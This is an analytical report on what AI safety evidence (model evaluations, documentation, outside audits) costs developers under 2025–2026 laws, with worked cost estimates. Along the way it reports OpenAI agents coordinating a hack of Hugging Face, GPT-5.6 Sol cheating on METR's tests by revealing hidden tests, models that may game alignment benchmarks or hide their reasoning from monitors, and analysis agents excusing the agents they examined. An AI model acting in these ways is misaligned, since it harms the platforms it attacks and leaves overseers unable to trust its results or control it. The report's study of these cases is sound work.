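# What AI safety evidence costs, and how the cost shapes the practices developers adopt

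## What assurance evidence is and who requires it

Assurance evidence is the test results, documents and audit findings that a company produces to convince someone else that a system is acceptably safe. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear reactors have produced it for decades. AI developers started later, publishing safety tests voluntarily in the early 2020s. Since 2025, laws in the European Union and several American states have begun to require such evidence. Some of the legal duties fall on frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others fall on downstream developers, which build products on a model that another company usually trained.

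Producing evidence takes money, staff time and computing, and it causes delay. Together these make up the evidence cost. Implementation cost is separate, and is what a developer spends on the safety practice itself, whether or not anyone ever sees it. For a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, the implementation costs are building the filter, running it on every conversation and frustrating biology students whose requests it wrongly refuses. The evidence costs are paying specialists to attack the filter so that a regulator can read the results, writing those results up and giving an auditor access. A rule can raise one cost with little effect on the other. Making the filter cheaper takes engineering, but a shared test or a shorter form may be enough to reduce the evidence cost.

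Testing can be both safety work and evidence, because the same test can show engineers what to fix and show a regulator that the fix worked. An estimate of evidence cost will therefore be too high unless it subtracts the cost of tests a developer would have run anyway. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar but not identical distinction between administrative costs, such as producing the paperwork a rule requires, and substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Safety tests that a regulator orders don't fit neatly into either category, and they are a large part of what regulators ask for with AI models.

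### The nuclear-grade premium

O'Keefe and Frazier cite the "nuclear premium" as an example of costly regulation. This is the extra price of ordinary building materials when they are used in a nuclear plant. They attribute it to quality-control and quality-assurance requirements, and put it at 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. The original study does not support reading those figures as the cost of producing evidence.

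Dawson and Sabharwall (2017), in *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers*, priced the concrete and structural steel in a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor twice, once with nuclear-grade prices and installation times for the safety-related parts of the plant and once with ordinary prices and times throughout. In the nuclear-grade calculation, concrete cost $63.82 per kilowatt of capacity, including a premium of $14.88, and steel cost $143.61, including a premium of $59.06. The premium was therefore about 23% of the total cost for concrete and 41% for steel, which is a mark-up over ordinary material of about 30% and 70%.

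The study used unit prices and labour hours from 2007. Nuclear-grade structural steel cost $4,447 a tonne, compared with $2,008 for ordinary structural steel, and took 58 hours a tonne to install instead of 13. At the study's wage of about $44 an hour, the purchase price accounts for a little over half of the extra cost per tonne, and installation accounts for the rest. Neither figure separates the cost of documentation from the cost of physical work. The higher purchase price may reflect tighter manufacturing, or test certificates and records that trace each beam back to its mill. The extra hours may reflect more careful assembly, or time spent waiting for an inspector. The steel crew in the calculation consists of carpenters, iron workers, labourers and machine operators, so the labour hours exclude the time engineers spend documenting the job in an office.

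Part of the premium pays for a different product. Matthew Wald writes in the *Breakthrough Journal* that nuclear-grade concrete needs a more exact mixture of water and cement, so that it does not crack as it sets, and a far denser network of steel bars. More careful mixing is an implementation cost, whether or not anyone checks it. The denser bars probably explain little of the 23%, because Dawson and Sabharwall's price per cubic metre appears to assume the same weight of reinforcing steel in both grades. At the other extreme, a former ship's engineer officer in Atomic Insights' *Are Nuclear Power Costs "Out of Control"* recalls a repair that took under an hour but needed a work package nearly two inches thick. Preparing the package took at least 80 hours of labour, and the whole job took more than four days. Almost all of that is evidence cost, but this is one person's memory of one repair.

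The paperwork share of the nuclear premium is therefore unknown. The 23% and 41% figures are upper limits on any paperwork included in material prices and site labour, and they exclude documents that office staff write. Dawson and Sabharwall called for a cost-benefit analysis of the premium. Most published figures for "compliance cost", in AI and elsewhere, have the same problem because they combine the cost of making a product safer with the cost of proving that it is.

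### The forms evidence takes

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. For example, a developer might give a model fifty hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Documentation is the written record of what the developer built, tested and decided. It can include routine details. The transparency report that California requires with each new frontier model, for instance, includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

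In an audit, an independent party examines a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. For example, if a company requires two people to approve any copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an auditor can check a month of access logs for copies with only one approval. California's new law on AI auditors uses "audit" in roughly this sense. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. Such an audit may examine the company much more than the model.

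A safety case is an argument together with its supporting evidence. Its top claim might be that a model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. That claim depends on two others, that the model fails the relevant laboratory tasks and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out its best performance. Test scores support the first, and records of the testers' methods and hours support the second. If the testers did not try hard enough, the low scores prove little and the top claim is unsupported.

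In a conformity assessment, a maker or an outside body shows, before sale, that a product meets its legal requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm selling software that screens job applicants will have to check its technical documentation and its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product) against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. For most high-risk uses the firm may do the assessment itself, but some biometric systems need an outside body.

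These forms of evidence build on one another. A safety case needs evaluations, and an auditor needs documents to read, so adding up the separate costs of each form can count the same work twice.

### Fixed, per-model and recurring costs

A developer pays for some evidence once, for some with each model, and for some every year whether or not it releases a model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes all three kinds of cost. A large developer must first write a safety framework, which is a fixed cost. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, it must then review the framework each year, post a transparency report before or at each deployment, and, every three months unless it sets another schedule, send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

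The mix of fixed, recurring and per-model costs determines which companies find the burden heavy. A large developer on the default schedule that releases one model in a year owes six documents: one review, one transparency report and four summaries. If it releases six models, it owes eleven documents, fewer than two per model. The documents differ greatly in length, and some years also require incident reports, but costs are spread across models in the same way. Fixed and recurring costs shrink per model, and per dollar of revenue, as a company grows. Per-model costs are heaviest for a company that releases often.

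Delay is part of the cost because a finished product earns nothing while it waits for its evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier describe the opportunity cost of a regulation as the gap between what a firm's resources would have earned in their best use and what they earned in compliance. They also cite environmental impact statements, the studies that American federal agencies must write before major projects. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that these cost between $250,000 and $2 million each and took 1,675 days on average, more than four and a half years. For a large project, a wait that long can easily cost more than the document.

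A similar but shorter calculation applies to an AI model. Suppose a product would bring in $10 million a month and an outside test delays its release by six weeks. The developer forgoes up to $15 million in that time, possibly many times the tester's fee. The loss is smaller if customers buy later, and larger if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. Testing adds no delay if it runs alongside other work the release was waiting for anyway, so the length of a test is a poor guide to how long it delays a release.

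Computing can also be expensive, and the developer under examination sometimes pays for it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Who demands evidence as of December 2026

| Law | Whom it covers | What they must produce | Dates |
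|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documentation, information for downstream developers, a summary of training content; above the threshold, also evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, or for safety functions in regulated products; no computing threshold | Risk-management records, technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
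| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; large developers also a safety framework and risk summaries | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to designate them as verifiers; no AI developer | Applications and yearly reports on methods and independence | Signed 9 September 2026; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
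| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework, transparency reports, risk summaries, a yearly outside audit | Signed July 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from August 2026 and the rest a year later. Downstream developers gain the most from the extra time, because the high-risk duties depend on how a system is used. A ten-person firm with a hiring tool falls under them even if it has never trained a model. The duties for general-purpose models mostly apply to the companies that train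 them.

For those companies, the thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. O'Keefe and Frazier defend this as a rough test of who can afford to comply. In 2023, training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, and a company that can spend that much on one model can also afford lawyers. But computing gets cheaper, so each year companies with less money can reach the same threshold. California partly guards against this by also considering revenue. A developer above 10²⁶ operations but below $500 million in revenue must still produce a shorter transparency report, but only larger developers must produce the framework and regular risk summaries. Besides checking individual companies, SB 53 is a way to generate evidence about AI risk for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026),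 which also credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The text of SB 813 states that it requires no one to engage a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the two bills "new audit requirements", which suggests that developers must now undergo audits. SB 813 places obligations on the state, which must write criteria for verifiers, and on the verifiers themselves. Verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, but not payment that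 depends on the result. AB 1405 adds a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered audits after that, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed both bills, arguing that a Californian audit regime would add to regulatory fragmentation. The concern about evidence cost is that a company will have to prove the same thing several times in several formats. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the state to accept, where practicable, audits and reports that a company prepared for substantially similar rules elsewhere. How much this saves depends on criteria that the state has yet to write.

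Those criteria may arrive early, and the voluntary framework may become mandatory. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the responsible agency to speed up implementation of both laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Two months later, the state recommended that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals that the legislature would have to act on.

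Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, already requires frontier developers to obtain an independent audit every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes this requirement and the act's rules on the auditor's access and on retaining and publishing the results. Because the audit is annual, a covered developer needs one even in a year when it releases nothing new.

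## What it costs to test a frontier model

Audits, transparency reports and safety cases all draw on evaluations. A serious evaluation of a frontier model needs time, computing power, tasks for the model to attempt, people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, experts to grade the results, and secure access to the model. Testers publish few prices, so a worked example is the only way to estimate what some of these inputs cost.

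### Computing and access

Many evaluations are agent benchmarks, sets of tasks that a model works through on its own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The computing cost is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), times the price per token. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, the tester runs each one five times, and each attempt uses ten million tokens at $3 per million. Each attempt costs $30, and the whole benchmark costs $30,000. Testing the model with four sets of tools and instructions raises the total to $120,000.

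A theft from METR, a leading tester, gives a rough idea of how much computing its work uses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to one of METR's accounts with a model developer and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day. In a security update, METR (2026) says its staff missed this partly because they were used to evaluations that consume very large numbers of tokens. METR's usage dashboard also had a gap, and spending had no natural limit because the developer had provided the credits for free. The theft suggests that METR's normal use is large, but doesn't show how large.

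Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without some of the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to help outside assessors set up OpenAI's Codex software. Without these, a tester can easily underestimate a model, because a safeguard may make it refuse a task it could do, and unfamiliar software may make it fail one. But testing two versions of a model doubles the number of attempts, and testing each version with two software set-ups doubles it again.

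Testers also need good security, because thieves would want a model without safeguards. METR keeps its most sensitive material, such as unreleased models and details of how developers train them, behind internal barriers. In May 2026, after a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public-facing services and internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. It has since hired a security lead, bought more help from an outside security firm and moved its public applications onto separate systems. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer. METR doesn't say how much any of this costs. Most of the costs are fixed, which makes it hard for small testers to enter the field.

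Meeting the conditions of access also takes time. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Sometimes the conditions also reduce what the public learns for the money spent. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. To check those conclusions, another researcher would have to negotiate access and gather the evidence again.

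### Tasks, human baselines and graders

Computing is the easiest input to price, but skilled labour can cost more. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. The original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and as models improved, METR (2026) had to build new ones. Not all of them resemble ordinary programming. To assess four developers in early 2026, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

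Models can't yet do much of this design work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. People therefore still have to write the tasks, test them and close the loopholes. If an expert paid $150 an hour spends 100 hours on each task, fifty tasks cost $750,000. The 100 hours is an assumption, and an open-ended challenge could easily take longer.

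The $150 rate is METR's assumption from a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know what the same progress costs when people make it. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. The Decoder reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each one-percent gain in speed. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. But the method is cheap, because volunteers had already done the work and left a public record of it.

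For most tasks no such record exists, so a tester has to pay people to attempt them. These attempts provide the human baseline needed to interpret a model's score. At $150 an hour, one attempt costs $1,200 for an eight-hour task and $30,000 for a 200-hour task, which takes five working weeks. Three attempts at each of twenty tasks would cost $72,000 for the eight-hour tasks and $1.8 million for the 200-hour tasks, assuming every attempt is completed.

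Grading adds more labour. A program can check whether code passes a set of tests, but an expert may still find passing code unusable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole and not just by automatic checks. If an expert spends half an hour on each of the 1,000 attempts in the benchmark above, grading takes 500 hours and costs $75,000, two and a half times the basic computing bill. A tester could grade only a sample, but would then learn less about rare failures.

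Proving high reliability is especially expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails fewer than one task in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 tasks without a single failure, and one faulty task that wrongly records a failure invalidates the result. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a time horizon at 99% success. Estimating one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get good human baselines. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse raise the same difficulty because they also need to be highly reliable.

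### Trials with human participants

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help, which a benchmark run on the model alone can't measure directly. The most direct test is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people without specialist training to two groups, let one use the model, and compare how many in each complete a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a pathogen.

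The cost of a trial depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers need to detect. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model. A trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% at the usual standard of statistical significance, and about 200 in each group to detect a rise to 20%. If each participant works for 40 hours at $50 an hour, the smaller trial costs $240,000 in pay and the larger one $800,000. Laboratory space, materials, supervisors and ethical review add to the cost.

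The smaller trial costs less, but if the model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 60 people in each group would miss the effect about two times in three. The developer could then report no significant effect for a dangerous model, and a reader who didn't check the group sizes would be falsely reassured. The participants' 40 hours also have to fit into a laboratory's schedule, so a trial with 400 people may take months, and by then the developer may have released a newer model.

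### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is one of the few pieces of outside safety work with a public price. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running coordinated a hack of the platform over several days. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, on contract to METR, then worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's summary, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed came from 7 July or later. METR (2026) took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free credits from OpenAI and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

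Semafor attributes all of that spending to the six days on site, or about $67,000 a day. METR's estimate covers the whole investigation, so the true daily figure is lower if the analysis continued after the team left.

The team found roughly 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The money went on reading this material, and the credits come to about $308 per transcript. Three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours in total, which is under seven minutes per transcript even if they do nothing else. Semafor compares the text of the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. At eight hours a novel and $150 an hour, people would need 80,000 hours to read it all, at a cost of $12 million, so METR used AI agents for much of the analysis.

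At the same hourly rate, the team's 144 hours on site would cost $21,600. Computing would then be about 95% of the direct cost, the reverse of the pattern for human baselines. But this leaves out a lot of labour. The hours on site don't include preparation or any writing done elsewhere, and METR published its report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the period in scope ended. OpenAI's staff also had to provide access and review the report for confidential information. The credits, though, probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000, since a developer presumably charges customers more for computing than it spends on it.

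People also have to check what the AI agents produce. Semafor reports that METR found its analysis agents sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining and described their conduct too charitably. Stan notes that the analysis used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. Part of the saving from using AI instead of human readers therefore comes from accepting lower-quality analysis, and a more careful investigation would need to spend some of that saving on checking.

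METR has reportedly estimated that a rigorous two-month version would cost over $10 million. At $67,000 a day, credits for the roughly 42 working days in two months would cost $2.8 million. The remaining $7.2 million would pay for more than 140 people at $150 an hour for the whole period, far more than such a team would need. If the estimate is right, it must include much heavier computing, much higher staff costs or a wider set of questions. In that case, scaling up the price of a short investigation in proportion to its length would underestimate the cost of a rigorous one.

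### Budgets, training costs and revenue

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to 14 August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That would pay for seven investigations at $10 million each if METR spent it on nothing else, but METR also plans to use the money to measure what models can do on their own, track whether AI is speeding up its own development, evaluate monitoring systems and carry out risk assessments. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the total isn't a yearly budget.

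METR says on its home page that it relies on donors to fund its staff and security, and that developers supply access and tokens. A developer's bill for an outside evaluation can therefore be much smaller than the full cost. This could change if more testers charge for their work, as SB 813 would allow verifiers in California to do.

California's two thresholds, a training run costing about $100 million at 2023 prices and yearly revenue of $500 million, are rough measures of what a developer can afford.

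| Item | Cost | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark computing with four set-ups (worked example) | $120,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Credits for the Hugging Face investigation | $400,000 | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Larger biology trial, participants' pay only (worked example) | $800,000 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Baselines for twenty 200-hour tasks (worked example) | $1.8 million | 1.8% | 0.4% |
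| Two-month investigation (reported estimate) | Over $10 million | Over 10% | Over 2% |

The largest developers would spend smaller shares than these, because their training runs and revenues are well above both yardsticks. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $10 million investigation is about one eight-thousandth of that. But if a developer just above California's revenue line released six models in a year and commissioned a $10 million investigation of each, it would spend $60 million, or 12% of its revenue.

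These shares leave out the cost of delay. An investigation of a past incident causes no delay, however, unless the developer stops releasing models until the investigation ends.

More funding also can't quickly increase the number of experienced testers. According to an account from inside METR that Haggstrom quotes in *The situation we are in*, METR and other independent organisations are badly under-resourced and struggle to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR has raised tens of millions of dollars, so part of the shortage is probably a lack of people who can do the work. If so, a law that requires more testing may at first raise testers' prices and lengthen their queues more than it increases the number of good tests.

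### Why informative tests are getting more expensive

A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, gives little information. As models improve, testers need harder tasks, and for agents these are usually longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's original measurements, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. At that rate, the price of one human baseline attempt at the edge of what models can do would rise from $1,200 to $9,600 in a year and to almost $77,000 in two years. By then, the task would take a person nearly 13 working weeks.

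Testers can instead estimate how long a task would take a person, which is much cheaper than paying someone to do it. But the result is less certain, because an error in the estimate directly affects the model's score. METR's November 2026 update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure even as they grow.

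Cheating by the model can also make a test's result unreliable. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates of the model's time horizon, which differ in how METR scored the attempts flagged as cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval, 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted them as failures, its standard method, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three robust.

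The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though all the figures come from the same attempts. Running the benchmark again would narrow the statistical error but wouldn't settle which figure is right. To do that, METR would have to close the loopholes and have people examine suspicious attempts, which takes expert time. It would also have to repeat this work for more capable models, because they may find loopholes that earlier models missed.

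Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would do little to settle this.

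In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave little weight to such benchmarks and to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. According to its progress report, METR instead used incidents in public documents, incidents that companies had disclosed to it privately, and cheating in its own tasks. This evidence is harder for a model to game, but also more expensive to collect. The four participating developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had to share their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR began the work in February and published in May.

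Some costs are falling. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. METR also argues that, for risks from misaligned models, periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than assessing each model at its release. A developer that releases many models would then pay for fewer assessments. Wider use of AI to run the tests could reduce costs further, if catching the AI's errors is not too expensive.

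Testers may be losing one of their cheapest sources of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester who can read it may find a plan to cheat in a single passage. In its assessment of early 2026, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. By December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

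When testers can't read a model's reasoning, they have to rely more on its behaviour, and rare behaviour takes many runs to observe. If a model sabotages its work in one run out of a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance that it happens at least once. At $30 a run, testing a single set-up costs about $90,000, and the tester still has to recognise the sabotage among those thousands of runs.

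## What documentation and outside audits cost frontier developers

After testing a model, a developer has to write up the results, and developers increasingly let outsiders check the write-up. Both cost little compared with training a frontier model, unless the outside audit is very deep. Finding auditors who are both qualified and independent is a harder problem.

### From safety framework to outside review

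A frontier developer's own staff write its safety documents. The first is the safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers the developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. With each major model, the developer also publishes a system card, which reports test results and safeguards. Anthropic also writes risk reports, where it uses this evidence to argue how dangerous its models are overall.

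According to METR's list of updates, it published five outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, two covering whole reports and three covering single sections. The review of a section of the February 2026 report came out in May, and reviews of two sections of the August report came out in October and November. METR published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, before either of those last two reviews.

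A reviewer needs more than the published text. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. For the February report, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

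Developers publish little about how many hours documentation takes. If a researcher earning €424,906 a year, a salary Anthropic once advertised, spent four hours on each of 25 answers, the answers would cost about €21,000. Writing the report and gathering its evidence probably takes much longer.

### The 0.07% to 1.34% estimate

In December 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the nonprofit The Future Society estimated what the strictest draft would cost the makers of general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the total cost at between 0.07% of the capital needed to build a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which no company had yet built, and 1.34% for a model trained with 10²⁴.

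The estimate has three parts. For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed five extra full-time staff for three months: three operations and legal officers, each paid €200,000 a year, and two researchers, each paid €424,906 a year. It also assumed that their work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training computation, reaching 5.3 months at 10²⁶ operations.

For external evaluation, The Future Society assumed outside experts at $3,000 a day for ten days a month, a flat fee of €30,000, and one and a half of the developer's own staff to help them. An ordinary evaluation takes one month and costs about €92,000. At 10²⁶ it takes three months and costs about €216,000. The Future Society put the chance of failure at 10% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one, and assumed that a model that fails always passes a second evaluation, so it multiplied the two costs by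 1.1 and 1.9. Documentation and a quality management system add a flat €360,000.

| | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total evidence cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Capital cost of the model | €60.7 million | €1,993 million |
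| Evidence cost as a share of the capital cost | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The percentage falls because the capital cost rises 33-fold between the two columns, while the evidence cost less than doubles. Staff pay makes up about two-thirds of the smaller model's capital cost, but chips and other hardware make up about 97% of the larger model's. A developer can use the same hardware for its next model, so charging all of it to one model understates the evidence's share of that model's cost, especially in the 0.07% figure. The Future Society defended this choice by arguing that raising the capital is the real bottleneck. That argument is reasonable for judging whether a company can afford to enter the field, but less so for judging how much evidence adds to the cost of each model.

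Other assumptions push the estimate up. It uses San Francisco salaries and counts five staff on top of the teams that already test models. A company without such a team would pay more. Unlike the draft, the final law requires a quality management system for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models as such, and leaving that system out would take about €330,000 off each total. The Future Society argued for stricter rules in the same document, but this doesn't appear to have biased every assumption in one direction.

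The estimate's biggest omission is the cost of delay. If each external evaluation takes three months and there is a 90% chance of needing a second, a 10²⁶ model would spend an average of 5.7 months being evaluated. If a product that earns $10 million a month had to wait that long, the developer would forgo up to $57 million, more than 35 times the total estimated cost of the evidence.

### The estimate with newer figures

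Leading developers rarely publish what their latest models cost to train, so any updated percentage has to assume a training cost. One possible assumption is $100 million, the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run at 2023 prices. The Future Society's figure of €1.41 million (about $1.5 million) is 1.5% of that, roughly 20 times the published 0.07%, which was measured against the price of the equipment. For a run costing $1 billion, it would be 0.15%.

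The estimate of what evidence costs also needs updating, because pay has risen and audits have become deeper. METR now offers salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. If five internal staff are paid at that rate for 5.3 months and six outside evaluators for a full year, the total is about $5 million, including documentation and one and a half staff to support the evaluators all year.

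| | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's total for a 10²⁶ model, $1.5 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Higher pay and six outside evaluators for a year, $5 million | 5% | 0.5% |

The second calculation overstates salaries by using the top one for everyone, but it leaves out computing, security and overheads. The evaluators account for $3 million of the $5 million. METR takes no fees, so a developer that works with it doesn't pay that part. A developer that releases several models in a year can spread the cost across them.

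In late 2025, METR told donors that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for its risk assessment work, which includes regular assessments of whole companies. Split equally among the four developers in the first round, that would be $1.25 million each, nearly three times what The Future Society allowed for external evaluation of its largest model. This is only a rough check, because METR was describing what it could usefully spend and the assessments also draw on research that it funds separately.

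### How deep an audit goes

These prices vary so much partly because "audit" covers very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. At the top level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

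The paper recommended the first level, which it called the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth weren't yet feasible. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of doing audits and stand to benefit from demand for them.

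METR's work shows what different depths require in practice.

| Depth | What the developer provides | Known effort |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report | Unredacted text, written answers, interviews | More than two dozen questions in one review |
| Assessment of risk at four companies | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning | One-month assessment window; report two months later |
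| Test of internal monitoring | Access to internal systems, from inside the company | One person for three weeks at Anthropic; two people for three weeks at OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluation | Equipment, workspace and internal tools | Six METR employees at Anthropic |

The OpenAI exercise took about 30 working days, if both researchers worked on it full time. The Future Society allowed as many expert-days for one complete evaluation of a 10²⁶ model, even though the two researchers examined only OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents.

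Deeper access creates burdens besides the auditor's time. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a narrower kind of audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper lists three burdens: information security risks, added expense, and possible damage to the company's reputation. It also describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, so that a company can start with a limited one.

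Brundage and colleagues propose reducing the security risk by showing the most sensitive material to only some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive to share at all. Both methods cost money to set up, and an auditor who sees only a summary has to trust the system that produced it.

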